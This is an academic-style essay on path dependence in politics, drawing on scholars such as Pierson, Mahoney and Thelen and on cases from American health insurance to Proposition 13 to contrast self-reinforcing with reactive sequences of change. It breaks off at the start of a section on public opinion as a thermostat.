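# Self-reinforcing and reactive sequences in political change, and what they imply for fast change driven by AI

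## Path dependence and its two kinds of sequence

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on which earlier events happened, and often on the order in which they happened. Economic historians, sociologists and political scientists use the idea to explain why places that began in similar conditions ended up far apart. Puffert's *Path Dependence* contrasts it with explanations based only on current conditions, since under path dependence a choice made for temporary reasons persists after those reasons are gone. The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, borrows an illustration from the sociologist Andrew Abbott. A group that has organized 40% of its potential members is in a very different position if it used to have 10% of them than if it used to have them all, and current membership alone would not show the difference.

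Earlier events can shape later ones in more than one way, though. Some political changes last because each step makes the next one in the same direction easier. Others matter because each step provokes a response, and the result may be nothing the people who acted first wanted. To work out the lasting effects of a rapid political change, including one that artificial intelligence might drive, we need to know which of these processes is happening.

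### One agency, two histories

Suppose a legislature votes, by a narrow margin, to create an agency that inspects fishing boats and insures the ones that pass.

Perhaps most boats pass. Banks start lending to the insured owners, who buy bigger boats, form an association and hire a lobbyist. When a new government proposes to close the agency, the association fights the proposal, and the agency ends up with a larger budget and more boats on its register. Ten years later, no bank will lend to a fisherman without the agency's certificate.

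Or perhaps a third of the fleet fails. The owners of the failed boats refuse to pay their fees, the agency fines them, and the fines alarm owners whose boats had passed. A movement to abolish the agency wins seats, then a majority, and closes the agency. It also strips the government of the power to license any trade.

When the agency has loyal clients, it is part of a *self-reinforcing sequence*, in which each step makes further steps in the same direction more likely. Economists use the term *increasing returns* when an option's benefit relative to the alternatives grows as more people choose it. The agency becomes harder to close each year, which is called *entrenchment*. If eventually no government can close it, the result is *lock-in*.

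If the same agency has determined enemies, it sets off a *reactive sequence*, a chain of causally linked events in which each step responds to the one before and may change or reverse its direction. The fee strike and the abolition campaign are *countermoves*, actions by people who lose from an earlier step or feel threatened by it. Some reactions are *negative feedback*, a response that pushes a system back against the last change. Pierson's example is the price of oil, where a sharp rise prompts conservation and exploration, and the price falls again. Other reactions lead to a new situation, as in the fishing dispute. The government began with the power to license trades, though it happened not to license boats, and after the vote it could not license anything.

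So "will it last?" can refer to the durability of an arrangement (how long the agency stays in force) or to the lasting effect of an event (the difference the founding vote makes to later outcomes, even if the agency is gone). The agency with enemies might last four years, and the vote that created it might still affect the law for decades.

### The opening moment

Many political scientists would call the week of that vote a *critical juncture*, a short period in which actors have unusually wide choice and their choices have long effects. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define it as a relatively short time when people's choices are substantially more likely to affect the outcome than they were before or will be after. "Short" is relative to what follows, so a decade can count as a juncture for an outcome a century later, but hardly for one the following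 year.

A juncture also belongs to a particular institution, so a period that remakes a country's party system may leave its type of regime unchanged. A juncture need not produce any change at all. If the fishing bill had failed by one vote, Capoccia and Kelemen would still count the week as a juncture, a "near miss" that ended with the old arrangement back in place.

Unlike the economists, Capoccia and Kelemen argue that in politics a few powerful people often make the choice that everybody else then lives with. In a standard economic example, the drivers on an island settle on one side of the road through many small chance events, as each driver follows the majority. Capoccia and Kelemen point to what actually happened in Europe. Paris got an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests then spread the French standard across much of the continent.

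### Mahoney's three features

In *Path dependence in historical sociology*, the sociologist James Mahoney (2000) combined these pieces into the most explicit definition. The philosopher Daniel Little quotes its core passages in *Path dependency and contingency*. For Mahoney, every path-dependent analysis has at least three features. First, the process is highly sensitive to early events. Second, those events are *contingent*, meaning that prior events or initial conditions cannot explain them (or, more modestly, that the theory in use could not have predicted them). Third, once they have happened, the process follows a relatively deterministic pattern with something like inertia, so it tends to keep moving toward a particular outcome.

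Mahoney then distinguishes two types of sequence that can have these features. In a self-reinforcing sequence, an institutional pattern forms and is reproduced over the long term. Little gives the American Interstate highway programme as an example of a structure that creates the conditions for its persistence. The programme favoured cars over rail in the 1950s, which made a financially viable passenger railway difficult to create now. A reactive sequence is, in Mahoney's words, a chain of "temporally ordered and causally connected" events.

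Inertia easily fits the agency with clients. It fits the agency with enemies less well, because nothing there stays on course in the ordinary sense. Mahoney's wording does allow for the second case, since he writes of contingent events that set in motion "institutional patterns or event chains" with deterministic properties. In a chain, the causal connection continues, in that each event makes the next one likely, even if the next one goes in the opposite direction. This seems a weaker kind of inertia, because somebody might have acted differently at every link, and the more links there are, the harder it is to believe that the first event determined the last.

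### What the term should cover

Not everyone wants one term for both kinds of sequence. The broadest usage comes from the historian William Sewell, whose *Three Temporalities* (1990) calls events path dependent when what happened earlier "will affect the possible outcomes" of a later sequence. Pierson argues that this may amount to little more than the claim that history matters, and out of context it does sound like a truism. But Sewell was criticizing Theda Skocpol, who had compared the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions as though they were separate trials of one experiment. Treating them as independent leaves out part of the explanation because, as Sewell pointed out, the Bolshevik leaders consciously modelled their efforts on the lessons of the French Revolution, and the Chinese Communists modelled themselves on the Bolsheviks and took direct aid from them.

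His definition also covers histories in which nothing stabilizes. One of his examples is Mark Traugott's study of Paris in 1848. After the February revolution, the new government set up the National Workshops, a relief organization for the unemployed with squads, brigades and a uniformed officer corps. By June it had about 120,000 members. Its director, Émile Thomas, cultivated the squad and brigade leaders to keep the workers moderate, and for some months this worked. Then the government dismissed him and moved to close the Workshops, and the same leaders took their men into armed revolt. The Workshops did not last, but the organization Thomas had built to keep the workers calm made the revolt larger and more effective than it would otherwise have been.

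The political scientist Margaret Levi defines path dependence much more narrowly. In a passage that Pierson quotes, she writes that it "has to mean, if it is to mean anything," that the costs of reversal are very high once a country has started down a track. She prefers the image of a tree to a path. A climber can turn around or clamber to another branch, but she tends to follow the one she started on.

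Pierson sides with Levi and limits the term "path dependence" to processes with increasing returns. On the same page, he grants that a path may matter "precisely because it tends to provoke a reaction in some other direction." He excludes such cases to avoid what the political scientist Giovanni Sartori called concept stretching, which is applying a term to more and more things until it no longer distinguishes between them. Pierson argues that different kinds of sequence arise in different ways and have different implications, and that a single label had bundled them together. He considers the alternative of a broad term with subtypes, which he credits to Mahoney, but has doubts about it because writers so often invoke path dependence without saying which kind they mean. He concedes that such disputes have no final answer, and mainly asks scholars to be clear and consistent.

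Bennett and Elman (2006), in *Complex Causal Relations and Case Study Methods*, split path dependence into four elements: causal possibility, contingency, the closure of alternatives, and constraint to the current path. Levi and Pierson focus almost entirely on closure and constraint, while Sewell's definition requires neither. Both histories of the fishing agency are path dependent by Sewell's definition, but only the one with loyal clients is by Levi's. Mahoney would count both as path dependent, provided the founding vote was contingent.

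Pierson defines path dependence narrowly because he wants to avoid muddle, and because he thinks increasing returns are common and social scientists have better theory about them. His reasons do not include reactions being rare or unimportant. They are fair grounds for a research programme, but the narrow definition carries a risk for forecasters. If only paths that become hard to leave count as path dependent, then "path-dependent changes are hard to reverse" is true by definition, and it doesn't help predict whether a particular new law will be hard to reverse. Mahoney's practice of naming both subtypes every time keeps that question open and also addresses most of Pierson's complaint.

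### Does the first event have to be contingent?

Mahoney's second feature, contingency, has drawn more objections. He makes it part of the definition of path dependence, whereas Sewell, who also believed that history is full of contingency, treated that as a separate empirical claim.

Requiring the event to be contingent does add something. Suppose that fishing boats had been sinking for years, and that every neighbouring country had already created an agency of the same kind. Anyone who knew this could have forecast the vote. The vote would still be a link in the causal chain, but the conditions behind it would explain the outcome about as well, and it would be odd to call the vote a turning point. García-Montoya and Mahoney (2019) argue in *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* that an individually important cause of a contingent outcome must itself be contingent. They call an event "critical"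 only if it is both unexpected and causally important.

But almost everything in politics has earlier causes. Dunning notes that Dan Slater and Erica Simmons deliberately avoid making contingency a defining attribute of critical junctures. They stress "critical antecedents", differences between countries that existed before the juncture and helped produce the result. Tulia Falleti and Julia Lynch object that a focus on contingency separates junctures from their context. Capoccia, in *Critical Junctures*, accepts that background conditions matter but doubts that they are enough to explain outcomes. He cites Thomas Ertman's account of the 1832 Reform Act, which changed how Britain elected its Parliament. Demand for reform went back to the mid-eighteenth century, rising in hard times and falling in prosperity or national emergency, but for decades it produced no such act. Ertman explains the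 eventual reform by a series of decisions between 1827 and 1835, with personal choices by the politicians Peel and Wellington at the centre.

The Reform Act is hard to call contingent by Mahoney's 2000 wording, because the long demand for reform explains a good part of it. Capoccia would call it contingent, because for him contingency means that people have real choices within the range of options set by prior conditions, and has nothing to do with randomness. On this view, the historian's job is to find out who decided, which alternatives were available, how close the deciders came to taking one, and what would probably have followed. Capoccia's account seems better for 1832 and for most legislation.

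Another difficulty is that what counts as contingent depends on the theory in use, a point Capoccia and Kelemen raise only in passing. If so, the same vote to found the agency could begin a path-dependent sequence for one scholar and an ordinary causal sequence for another with a better theory.

Mahoney has since softened his position. In the paper with García-Montoya, an event is contingent if it was not expected, given well-specified expectations, and contingency comes in degrees. They measure it by the share of possible worlds in which the event does not happen, so an event with an 80% probability is 20% contingent. Nobody can count possible worlds, so the number is only as reliable as the judgement behind it, but a scale still suits a case like 1832 better than a yes-or-no test. García-Montoya and Mahoney also allow that many small, unexceptional causes pushing the same way can produce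 a surprising outcome without any critical event. They leave open how often change happens this way.

The requirement, set in 2000, that the first event be contingent seems too strict as a condition for calling a sequence path dependent. Contingency has a narrower use in judging how much of a later outcome to credit to the first event and how much to the conditions behind that event. It does not help predict whether later events will reinforce the first one or react against it, because a reform that everyone expected can gain supporters or opponents just as an accidental one can.

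### When a change has just happened

Most of this vocabulary comes from scholars who already know how the change they are studying turned out. Mahoney describes the method as tracing a given outcome back to particular historical events. People living through a change don't know the outcome. A month after the vote, the fishing agency that will end up with a powerful lobby looks much like the one that will end up abolished. Each has an office, some inspectors, a list of boats, a few grateful owners and a few angry ones. A real agency would probably have both sorts of owner for years, so a self-reinforcing and a reactive sequence could start from the same vote and run side by side. The practical question is which kind has begun, or which is gaining, and that depends on whether the first steps are making further steps in the same direction easier or giving the losers both a reason to act and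 the means to do it.

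## How self-reinforcing sequences work

In 1940 about one American in ten had private health insurance. By 1960 about seven in ten had it, most of them through a job. This system grew out of a series of smaller decisions, without a single vote in Congress to choose it over a public one. *The Historical Logic of National Health Insurance* (Hacker 1998) traces that history, which shows the steps of a self-reinforcing sequence fairly clearly.

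The early choice came during the Second World War, when the federal government held down wages but let employers offer insurance on top. Firms short of workers therefore competed for them with health plans. In 1954 Congress confirmed that workers would owe no income tax on their employers' contributions to these plans. Between the war and 1954, President Truman asked Congress for national health insurance and failed to get it, and unions that had backed him bargained with employers for coverage instead.

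People then invested in the arrangement. Insurers built up sales forces and claims offices, large firms opened benefits departments, and union leaders could point to the health plan as a reason to join. In 1965 Congress created Medicare for the old and Medicaid for many of the poor, two groups that workplace insurance mostly missed. The new programmes met the most visible need and left fewer people with a reason to want a different system.

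Meanwhile, the employer-based system became harder to leave. Truman's main opponents had been the doctors. When Bill Clinton proposed universal coverage in 1993, he also faced a large insurance industry, small-business owners, and well over a hundred million people who had a plan through work and might lose it. His bill failed in Congress the next year. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 extended coverage mostly by building around employer plans. "Lock-in" is probably too strong a word, since a large enough majority could still replace the system, but the system is certainly entrenched. *Path dependency and contingency* describes such cases as ones where money, knowledge and organized interests gather around the first option, and going back is possible but "very difficult and uncommon."

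Hacker compares health insurance in the United States, Britain and Canada, and attributes much of the difference to the order of events. In the United States, private insurance enrolled much of the population before the government acted, the first public programmes covered only leftover groups such as the old and the poor, and the government paid to build up the medical industry before widening access to it. Each of these made a universal programme harder to pass.

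Americans' long-standing distrust of government might explain some of this without any self-reinforcement. But it doesn't easily explain why politicians of both parties now hesitate to cut Medicare, which is government insurance. People seem to defend whichever kind of insurance they already have.

### Arthur's four sources of increasing returns

Sydow et al. (2009) credit the economist Brian Arthur with the first formal theory of path dependence. Arthur wanted to know how one technology can beat another that might have served people better in the long run, and he identified four features that produce increasing returns. The economic historian Douglass North argued that all four also apply to institutions, and Pierson extended the argument to politics.

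Large *set-up costs* are one of the four. A new political party needs offices, candidates and local branches long before its members' dues can pay for them, while an established party already has these things. This is part of Pierson's explanation for the "frozen" party systems of Europe, where parties formed around old social divisions survived for generations. Pierson argues that the old investment still matters to today's choice, even though the money is already spent, because it brings benefits every year, whereas a rival would need a large new investment before it brought any.

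*Learning* matters because people get better at what they do repeatedly. In North's example, if the rules reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. *Historical Institutionalism in Comparative Politics* (Thelen 1999) describes Ben Schneider's research on Latin America, where governments handed out economic benefits case by case, so firms got used to lobbying officials individually and put little into business associations. Jonah Levy found that this sort of habit can cause problems later. The French state had long run much of the economy, and when it tried to hand over some of that role, no association was strong enough to take it on.

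*Coordination effects* arise when an option is worth more because other people's choices are compatible with it. Puffert attributes the persistence of the standard railway gauge partly to these effects. None of the early nineteenth-century equipment is still running, but track and rolling stock wear out at different times, so each replacement has to fit whatever remains. Political institutions can fit together similarly. German companies adapted to national vocational training and centralized wage bargaining by moving into high-skill manufacturing, and then depended on both. A government that wanted to abolish one would have to consider how firms would manage without it and whether the other would still work.

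Arthur's remaining source is *adaptive expectations*. A voter may like a new party best and still vote for an old one because she expects the new one to lose. If enough voters do the same, the new party will lose. The pressure to pick a winner is often stronger in politics than in markets, because many political prizes go to one side only. A firm with the second-best product can still make a living, but the side that finishes second in a revolution can be shut out of power, as in Pierson's example of the Mensheviks in 1917.

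Expectations look like the most fragile of Arthur's four sources. A workforce keeps its training after a surprising election, but supporters who stay with a party only because they expect others to stay can all change their minds within a week.

### Why politics is prone to increasing returns

Pierson argues that self-reinforcement is at least as common in politics as in the economy, and often harder to reverse. He bases this claim on four features of political life.

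The first is collective action. Someone with an annoying boss can look for another job on their own, but someone who wants to change a bad law needs many other people to act too, and each of them would prefer that the others did the work. Once a group has overcome this problem, it has an advantage over people who are still trying to organize.

Pierson supports the point with Theda Skocpol's count of American voluntary associations that had ever enrolled more than 1% of the population (or half that share, for single-sex groups). She found 58 since the 1830s, of which 26 were still above that threshold at the end of the 1990s. Of the 40 founded before 1900, ten were still above it. That is impressive after a century of upheaval, and groups below the threshold may still have had many members. But most of the 40 had dropped below it, and there is no benchmark for how many would have lasted without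 increasing returns.

Politics also has many institutions that people cannot simply leave. The state enforces a law on everyone it covers, so people adapt to it even if they would have voted against it. They train for the jobs it creates, form relationships around it, and come to think of themselves as veterans, pensioners or licensed fishermen. Each of these adjustments makes the alternative less attractive to them.

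Authority can also reinforce itself. People who control the government can use it to change the rules in ways that give them more control, so a small advantage can become a large one. Pierson draws on the political sociologist John Gaventa, whose work suggests that over long periods the weaker side may stop fighting, because it expects to lose or no longer sees the matter as open to dispute. A lack of opposition is therefore weak evidence of consent, since opponents may have given up decades ago.

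Pierson's last feature is opacity. A company that makes a bad product soon sees its sales fall, but the effects of a bad school policy may take fifteen years to appear and will have a dozen other possible causes. When effects are this hard to trace, people rely on their existing beliefs. They notice what confirms those beliefs and explain away the rest, so political outlooks also reinforce themselves.

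The same features weaken the two processes that economists expect to correct mistakes. *Competition* removes inefficient firms because rivals can take their customers, but a bad tax office has no rival to replace it. Pierson concedes that elections and relations between states are partial exceptions. *Learning* is slow when nobody can tell which policy caused which result. Even when officials work out what went wrong, they still have to change the institution, and that has become harder over time.

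Politicians may not want to switch course, because they usually face the difficulties of a switch themselves while their successors get the benefits. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security, the American public pension system. Stockman refused to waste political capital on what would be "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

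Many political institutions are also deliberately designed to be hard to change. The political scientist Terry Moe observed that people who design an agency know their opponents may soon be in office. To keep the agency out of their opponents' hands, they may build it so that they cannot control it either.

Pierson acknowledges a difficulty for his argument in a footnote: governments, unlike markets, can order everybody to switch at once. His example is Britain's move to the metric system. He replies that switching took few resources in that case, and the main problem was getting people to do it at the same time. That seems fair, and the switch is still incomplete, since British road signs give distances in miles. But political authority can still break a pattern that private actors would never have escaped on their own, as well as widen a small advantage. Pierson makes a good case that politics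 is prone to self-reinforcement, but his evidence for how strong the tendency is consists mostly of illustrations.

### What keeps an institution going, and what would end it

Increasing returns explain why people stay with an arrangement that benefits them. Institutions also survive for other reasons. Mahoney sorts the explanations for their survival into four kinds, and for each he describes a different way the institution might end.

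| Explanation | Why the institution persists | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | People calculate that keeping it pays better than switching | Competition or learning changes the calculation |
| Functional | It serves a purpose within a larger system | An outside shock changes what the system needs |
| Power | An elite benefits from it and can defend it | The elite weakens, or subordinate groups grow stronger |
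| Legitimation | People believe that it is right or proper | Those beliefs or values change |

Under any of these explanations, an institution can persist even if it was not the best one available at the start. When it persists because a powerful elite defends it, the institution may have created that elite.

Thelen similarly argues that different institutions rest on different foundations, so different events will disrupt them, and an observer can often tell in advance which events to watch for. Her cases help illustrate Mahoney's scheme, although most combine more than one explanation.

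Wage bargaining shows the utilitarian case most clearly. In the 1960s and 1970s, unions and employers in Denmark and Sweden negotiated wages nationally and kept the gap between skilled and unskilled workers small. The system survived several shocks in the 1970s, but it began to break down in the 1980s, when changes in production and markets gave skilled workers much more bargaining power. The same changes did little harm to Germany's bargaining system, which had always allowed larger differences in pay.

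One functional explanation concerns welfare states designed around a single male breadwinner, which fitted an economy where most married women stayed at home. As more women took jobs, that fit got worse, but the same change suited the Scandinavian and American systems, which already supported women's employment in different ways. Pierson warns against assuming that an institution exists because it is useful, since it may have begun by accident and survived for other reasons. Even if it is useful, a good explanation would identify who keeps it running and why.

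Power is a clearer example of self-reinforcement. In Mexico, the ruling party, the PRI, kept the support of organized labour through patronage, which reached ordinary workers and gave many of them their jobs. When economic crisis reduced what the party could hand out, its dominance weakened.

Thelen also compares Italy with Sweden, each of which had one dominant party for decades after the war. The Swedish Social Democrats lost the 1976 election, and the party system carried on much as before. The Italian Christian Democrats depended on state resources to reward their supporters, so when corruption scandals led to their defeat, they lost the means to recover, and the party system soon changed. Before those defeats, the two parties would have seemed about equally durable if judged only by their years in office.

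Mahoney's example of legitimation comes from *Belated Feudalism* (1991), a book on American labour law by the political scientist Karen Orren. Through the nineteenth century and into the twentieth, American judges applied rules on masters and servants that dated back to medieval England. A worker who had agreed to stay for a year and quit after ten months might lose his pay for all ten. An employer could sue another for luring away his worker. These rules fitted poorly with the American ideal of free contract. Orren argues that judges kept them because they believed the rules were right and that they had a duty to follow precedent. Each decision also gave later judges another precedent to follow, so the sequence reinforced itself even if no judge gained anything from it.

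However, employers clearly did gain from the old rules, and a historian who preferred a power explanation could tell much the same story. The end of those rules doesn't show which explanation is right. In 1935 Congress gave workers a legal right to organize and bargain, and in 1937 the Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four. That vote came after years of strikes and a landslide election, while President Roosevelt was threatening to enlarge the Court. Perhaps the judges' beliefs had changed, but it is at least as likely that their opponents had become too strong to resist.

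Legitimacy can also depend on how people think others are behaving. The political scientist Bo Rothstein, whose work Thelen discusses, argues that middle-class voters support universal welfare states largely because they believe everyone pays a fair share. If richer people start buying private services and resent paying for the public ones as well, that support may disappear. *The Swedish Covid-19 strategy and voluntary compliance* argues more generally that people may reconsider an earlier choice and leave the path if they find it illegitimate or seriously faulty. It calls this reconsideration a reactive sequence, so a self-reinforcing sequence can end in a reactive one.

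Several of these explanations apply to American employer health insurance. Workers with good plans have judged that they are better off keeping them, insurers have money and lobbyists, and many people think a job should come with health cover. A reform that dealt with only one of these would leave the others in place, which is probably one reason the system has survived so much criticism.

### Does the economics carry over?

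Some economists doubt that harmful lock-in is common, even in markets. The most famous case is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David explained as an early accident that has outlasted more efficient layouts. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reexamined the evidence for the best-known rival, the Dvorak keyboard, and found it thin. Dvorak himself had apparently directed the most-cited trial.

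Their broader argument, from 1995, is that avoidable mistakes should be rare. If nobody could have known at the time that another choice would turn out better, the original choice was reasonable, and it is misleading to call the result inefficient. If somebody could have known, they could have made money from the better option. Investors will often fund something that loses money now and pays later, and patents and property rights let them collect the gains.

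Pierson accepts that the argument about investors has considerable merit where firms are choosing products. It works less well when the gains go to other people. A company that moves to a growing industrial district makes the place more attractive to suppliers and skilled workers, but it can't charge them for that. The argument works even less well for institutions, since someone who designs an honest court system can't patent it and collect royalties. The markets that are supposed to correct mistakes also depend on property law and courts, which Liebowitz and Margolis take for granted. Pierson agrees that a policymaker may have little use for the idea of mistakes nobody could have foreseen, but a historian who wants to know why two countries ended up so different still needs it.

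These replies are convincing for institutions. The economists' debate also conflates the claim that the winning option was worse with the claim that it is hard to reverse. Crouch et al. (2002) present path dependence as a challenge to theories in which rational actors reach efficient outcomes, so the first claim matters a good deal to economists. The second matters more for political change, where both excellent and terrible institutions can become entrenched. People also disagree about what politics is for, so there may be no shared standard for calling an outcome inefficient, and the PRI, for example, presumably considered its own patronage quite efficient.

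The political scientist Herman Schwartz has a more basic doubt about whether increasing returns fit historical institutionalism at all. Historical institutionalism, the school to which Pierson and Thelen both belong, explains politics through the development of institutions over long periods. There are good reasons for his doubt. In Arthur's model, an option spreads because each person who adopts it makes it more useful to the next. But when a landlord controls the local court and uses it to keep his tenants poor, they stay because he has taken away their alternatives, and the arrangement may be getting worse for them every year.

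Pierson partly concedes this when he calls political authority a source of path dependence "quite distinct" from those that Arthur and North discuss. Ian Greener goes further and argues that path dependence need not involve increasing returns, because a policy can gather momentum from ideology alone. Using "increasing returns" for landlords and judges as well would stretch the concept in the way Pierson wanted to avoid.

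The simplest solution is to treat "self-reinforcing" as the wider term and to keep "increasing returns" for cases in which an option becomes more rewarding to those who choose it. Mahoney's scheme allows this, since only his utilitarian explanation closely resembles Arthur's. But Arthur proved his results for people choosing freely among technologies, so they may not hold for tenants and landlords. Using the wider term also requires evidence that an arrangement is reinforcing itself. If an elite defends an institution equally well every year, the institution is stable, but it doesn't become harder to remove.

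### When the losers stay

Thelen agrees that the idea of increasing returns has important uses in the study of politics, but she argues that the keyboard model is "both too contingent and too deterministic" to be a general guide. In the model, almost any outcome is possible at the beginning and small accidents decide which one occurs, whereas in real politics history has already ruled out most options. The model also assumes that the path can only narrow afterwards.

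The objection about how sequences begin is easier to answer. Thelen herself notes that Arthur was more careful on this point than David. Pierson suggests that models with only two possible end states probably fit most social cases better than models with an unlimited number. Self-reinforcement needs at least two options that could have won, which the United States had in 1945, but it doesn't need a completely open start.

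People who lose a political fight usually remain citizens with votes and grievances, whereas firms that bet on the wrong standard go out of business. The political losers may comply with an institution for years while looking for a chance to change it.

A head start doesn't guarantee survival either. Thelen points out that many early labour organizations failed, such as German unions organized by skill and Swedish ones organized by the material their members worked with. Some arrangements look locked in but last only because their supporters keep working to hold a coalition together.

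Defenders of the lock-in model can answer part of this. Levi's definition allows for later choice points and requires only that reversal be difficult. Pierson's argument about authority also explains how winners might weaken the losers until they no longer matter. This sometimes happens, but it depends on what the winners do and what resources the losers have left, so defenders cannot simply assume it. Thelen advises asking who has a stake in an institution, what sustains that stake, and how people without a stake are kept out.

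One of her examples shows that losers can gain a lot without overturning the system imposed on them. American employers imposed job classifications, which sorted work into fixed categories and helped managers control it. The unions were too weak to abolish the system, so they accepted the categories and gradually attached rules about who could do which job. These rules eventually gave the unions a good deal of control over the workplace. By the 1990s, unions were defending job classifications against attacks from employers.

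## How reactive sequences work

In a reactive sequence, every event is a response to an earlier one, so the same events in a different order would have led to a different outcome. Mahoney calls this property *inherent sequentiality*. For example, American unions were responding to their employers' actions when they accepted job classifications and then filled them with their own rules.

A list of events doesn't show how one led to another. In 1993, for example, governments concluded a round of world trade talks. In 1996 a cattle disease frightened European shoppers. The European Union then lost a trade dispute over beef, and in 2000 the European Commission published a paper on precaution. In *The Promise of Critical Historical Institutionalism for EU Trade Policy Analysis*, De Ville (2013) explains how these events were connected.

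The Uruguay Round of trade talks went beyond tariffs and quotas by limiting governments' freedom to set their own food-safety rules and giving them a stronger procedure for challenging each other's. The United States and Canada used that procedure against the European ban on hormones in meat, and won. The EU could have complied by lifting the ban, but the ruling came during the panic over "mad cow disease", when consumers were suspicious of beef. In 1999 the Council of Ministers and the European Parliament declared that the ban would stay, and asked the Commission to put precaution at the centre of its consumer policy. The Commission's paper followed, and European policy on genetically modified crops became much more restrictive, so trade rules meant to restrain food regulation had helped to increase it.

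### When two chains meet

One chain of events ran from the trade talks to the ruling, and another, with separate causes, ran from infected cattle to frightened shoppers. A *conjuncture* is a point where two such chains meet. Conjunctures matter to Mahoney because a historian could explain every step in both chains and still have been unable to predict when they would meet. If the ruling had come five years before the panic, the EU might have lifted the ban without much fuss.

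The result also depends on the conditions each chain of events has produced before they meet. When the world depression of the 1930s reached Central America's coffee economies, El Salvador had a communist uprising, Nicaragua a nationalist revolt, and Costa Rica a milder social-democratic opposition. The sociologist Jeffery Paige attributes much of the difference to existing relations between landowners and workers in each country.

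### From surface coal to the steam engine

Mahoney's main example is the sociologist Jack Goldstone's account of why industrialization began in England. The country was short of wood and had plenty of coal near the surface, so people burned coal to keep warm. Over several generations they used up the coal that was easy to reach, so miners dug deeper, and the deeper pits filled with water. Mine owners needed better pumps, and in 1712 Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine that could drive one. It wasted so much fuel that it was hardly worth running anywhere except at a coal mine, where fuel was almost free. Other engineers, notably James Watt, made it more efficient. Better pumping made coal cheaper, which made iron cheaper, and cheap coal and iron together made railways and steamships practical.

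Each step up to Newcomen's steam pump responded to a problem that the previous step had created. Nobody who dug surface coal in 1600 was trying to bring about a railway. The order also mattered, because few people would have bought a steam pump before the mines were deep enough to flood.

After Newcomen's engine, cheap coal made engines cheaper to run, and more engines meant more coal. Railways carried coal to new customers and bought a lot of iron. It seems more accurate to call the chain reactive up to the engine and mostly self-reinforcing afterwards, though Mahoney can still call all of it reactive, since a response need not change direction.

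The example is also limited as a guide to politics because nobody in it is trying to undo what somebody else has done. The obstacle is water in a mine, which has no interests and doesn't organize. The coal story shows how a series of responses can end somewhere nobody planned, but we can learn very little about backlash from it.

Goldstone has also argued for a much more dramatic chain. In November 1688 the wind in the English Channel allowed a Dutch fleet to land William of Orange, who took the throne from a Catholic king. With a different wind, Goldstone argues, England would have lost the political freedom that brought scientific experimenters and entrepreneurs together, nobody would have developed the steam engine, and the world would still be agrarian. Collins (2004), in *The Uses of Counter-Factual History*, thinks this very unlikely, because networks of scientists existed across Europe,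 and at times in the Islamic world and China, and entrepreneurs existed in many places. Collins argues that if the two groups had not come together in eighteenth-century England, they would probably have done so elsewhere, or in England later.

The slow pace of industrialization adds to these doubts. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimates that British productivity grew by about 0.3% a year before 1830 and 0.75% a year afterwards. This faster growth came more than a century after Newcomen's engine, which left plenty of time for other causes to produce the same result. Still, Collins prefers Goldstone's theory to most stories of this type, because it spells out its links and other scholars can test them one at a time.

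### Where a reaction can lead

Some reactions restore the old state of affairs. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare to cover very large medical bills and, in time, prescription drugs. The people covered had to pay the whole cost, including an extra tax of up to $800 a year on those with higher incomes. Many of them already had similar cover from former employers, and they protested loudly about paying for something they didn't need. The House of Representatives had passed the final bill by 328 votes to 72, but sixteen months later it voted 360 to 66 to repeal it. Repeal restored nearly all of the old system, but the episode may have had lasting effects. Congress did not add drug cover to Medicare until 2003, and it made that programme voluntary.

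Other reactions start a cycle. In 1984 Ronald Reagan barred American family-planning money from foreign organizations that performed or promoted abortion. Bill Clinton dropped the rule in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama dropped it in 2009. Donald Trump restored it in 2017, Joe Biden dropped it in 2021, and Trump restored it again in 2025. The cycle has probably continued only because a president can reverse the rule with a signature and neither party has been able to take that power away from the other.

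A reaction can also produce a third outcome, which nobody sought. California's local tax assessors had long made informal allowances that kept homeowners' taxes low even as house prices rose. Reformers who wanted a more rational property tax modernized the system, but this ended the allowances and tax bills went up. Activists on both the left and the right proposed remedies. The first major one to pass was a conservative measure, Proposition 13, which strictly limited property taxes in 1978 and left the state barely able to raise them. The sequence then became self-reinforcing, as Republicans across the country took up tax relief and Democrats who saw how popular it was moved away from more progressive plans.

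The people who react can also be surprised by the outcome. In Nicaragua, many large coffee growers resented the Somoza dictatorship for shutting them out of power, and in the 1970s they joined the Sandinista revolution against it. The revolution removed Somoza, but the new socialist government threatened the growers' property, and by the end of the 1980s they had abandoned it.

The Medicare expansion was probably easy to repeal because it was new. Few people relied on the benefits yet, but the tax was already due. If the same protest had begun ten years later, repeal would have taken drug coverage away from millions of patients. A third outcome seems more likely when the people who object to a change can't simply go back, or when others can use their anger for a different purpose.

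### Who reacts, and to what

In *Countermobilization* (2023), the political scientist Eric Patashnik examines what makes some policies provoke a backlash, using American cases that range from immigration and trade to health care and gun control. He argues that a policy risks a backlash when it imposes losses, goes further than the public will accept, or disturbs arrangements to which people are strongly attached. Party polarization adds to the risk, presumably in part because one of the two parties is usually ready to lead angry people, so they don't have to build an opposition from nothing.

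The Medicare revolt fits the claim about losses. The California case fits the claims about both losses and attachments, and it shows that people will defend a benefit no law promised them. Case studies like these are good for showing how a backlash formed but less useful for estimating how likely one is. That would require counting similar policies that met no backlash, and many policies impose losses without provoking much reaction.

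A policy can also gain opponents when it begins to affect things that matter to people who had previously ignored it. De Ville describes trade policy before the Uruguay Round, at least outside agriculture, as a matter for trade officials and the biggest exporters. Once trade agreements affected food and the environment, consumer groups, environmental organizations and parliaments became involved. Talks on a global investment treaty, which many feared would take too much power from national governments, helped mobilize the movement that disrupted the 1999 trade summit in Seattle.

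Karen Alter and Michael Zürn (2020) define backlash politics narrowly. Its supporters must want to return to an earlier social condition, they must have extraordinary goals or use extraordinary tactics, and their cause must have entered mainstream public debate. This definition usefully separates backlash from ordinary opposition, since journalists apply the word to almost any complaint. But it leaves out many reactions. A trade association that quietly persuades a ministry to delay a rule has reacted, perhaps more effectively than a crowd would have. A reaction can therefore be under way even when there is no backlash in this sense.

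### The public as a thermostat

Public opinion can also push back without anybody being angry. In *The Public as Thermostat*, published in 1995, the political scientist Christopher Wlezien starts from a simple equation:

R = P* − P

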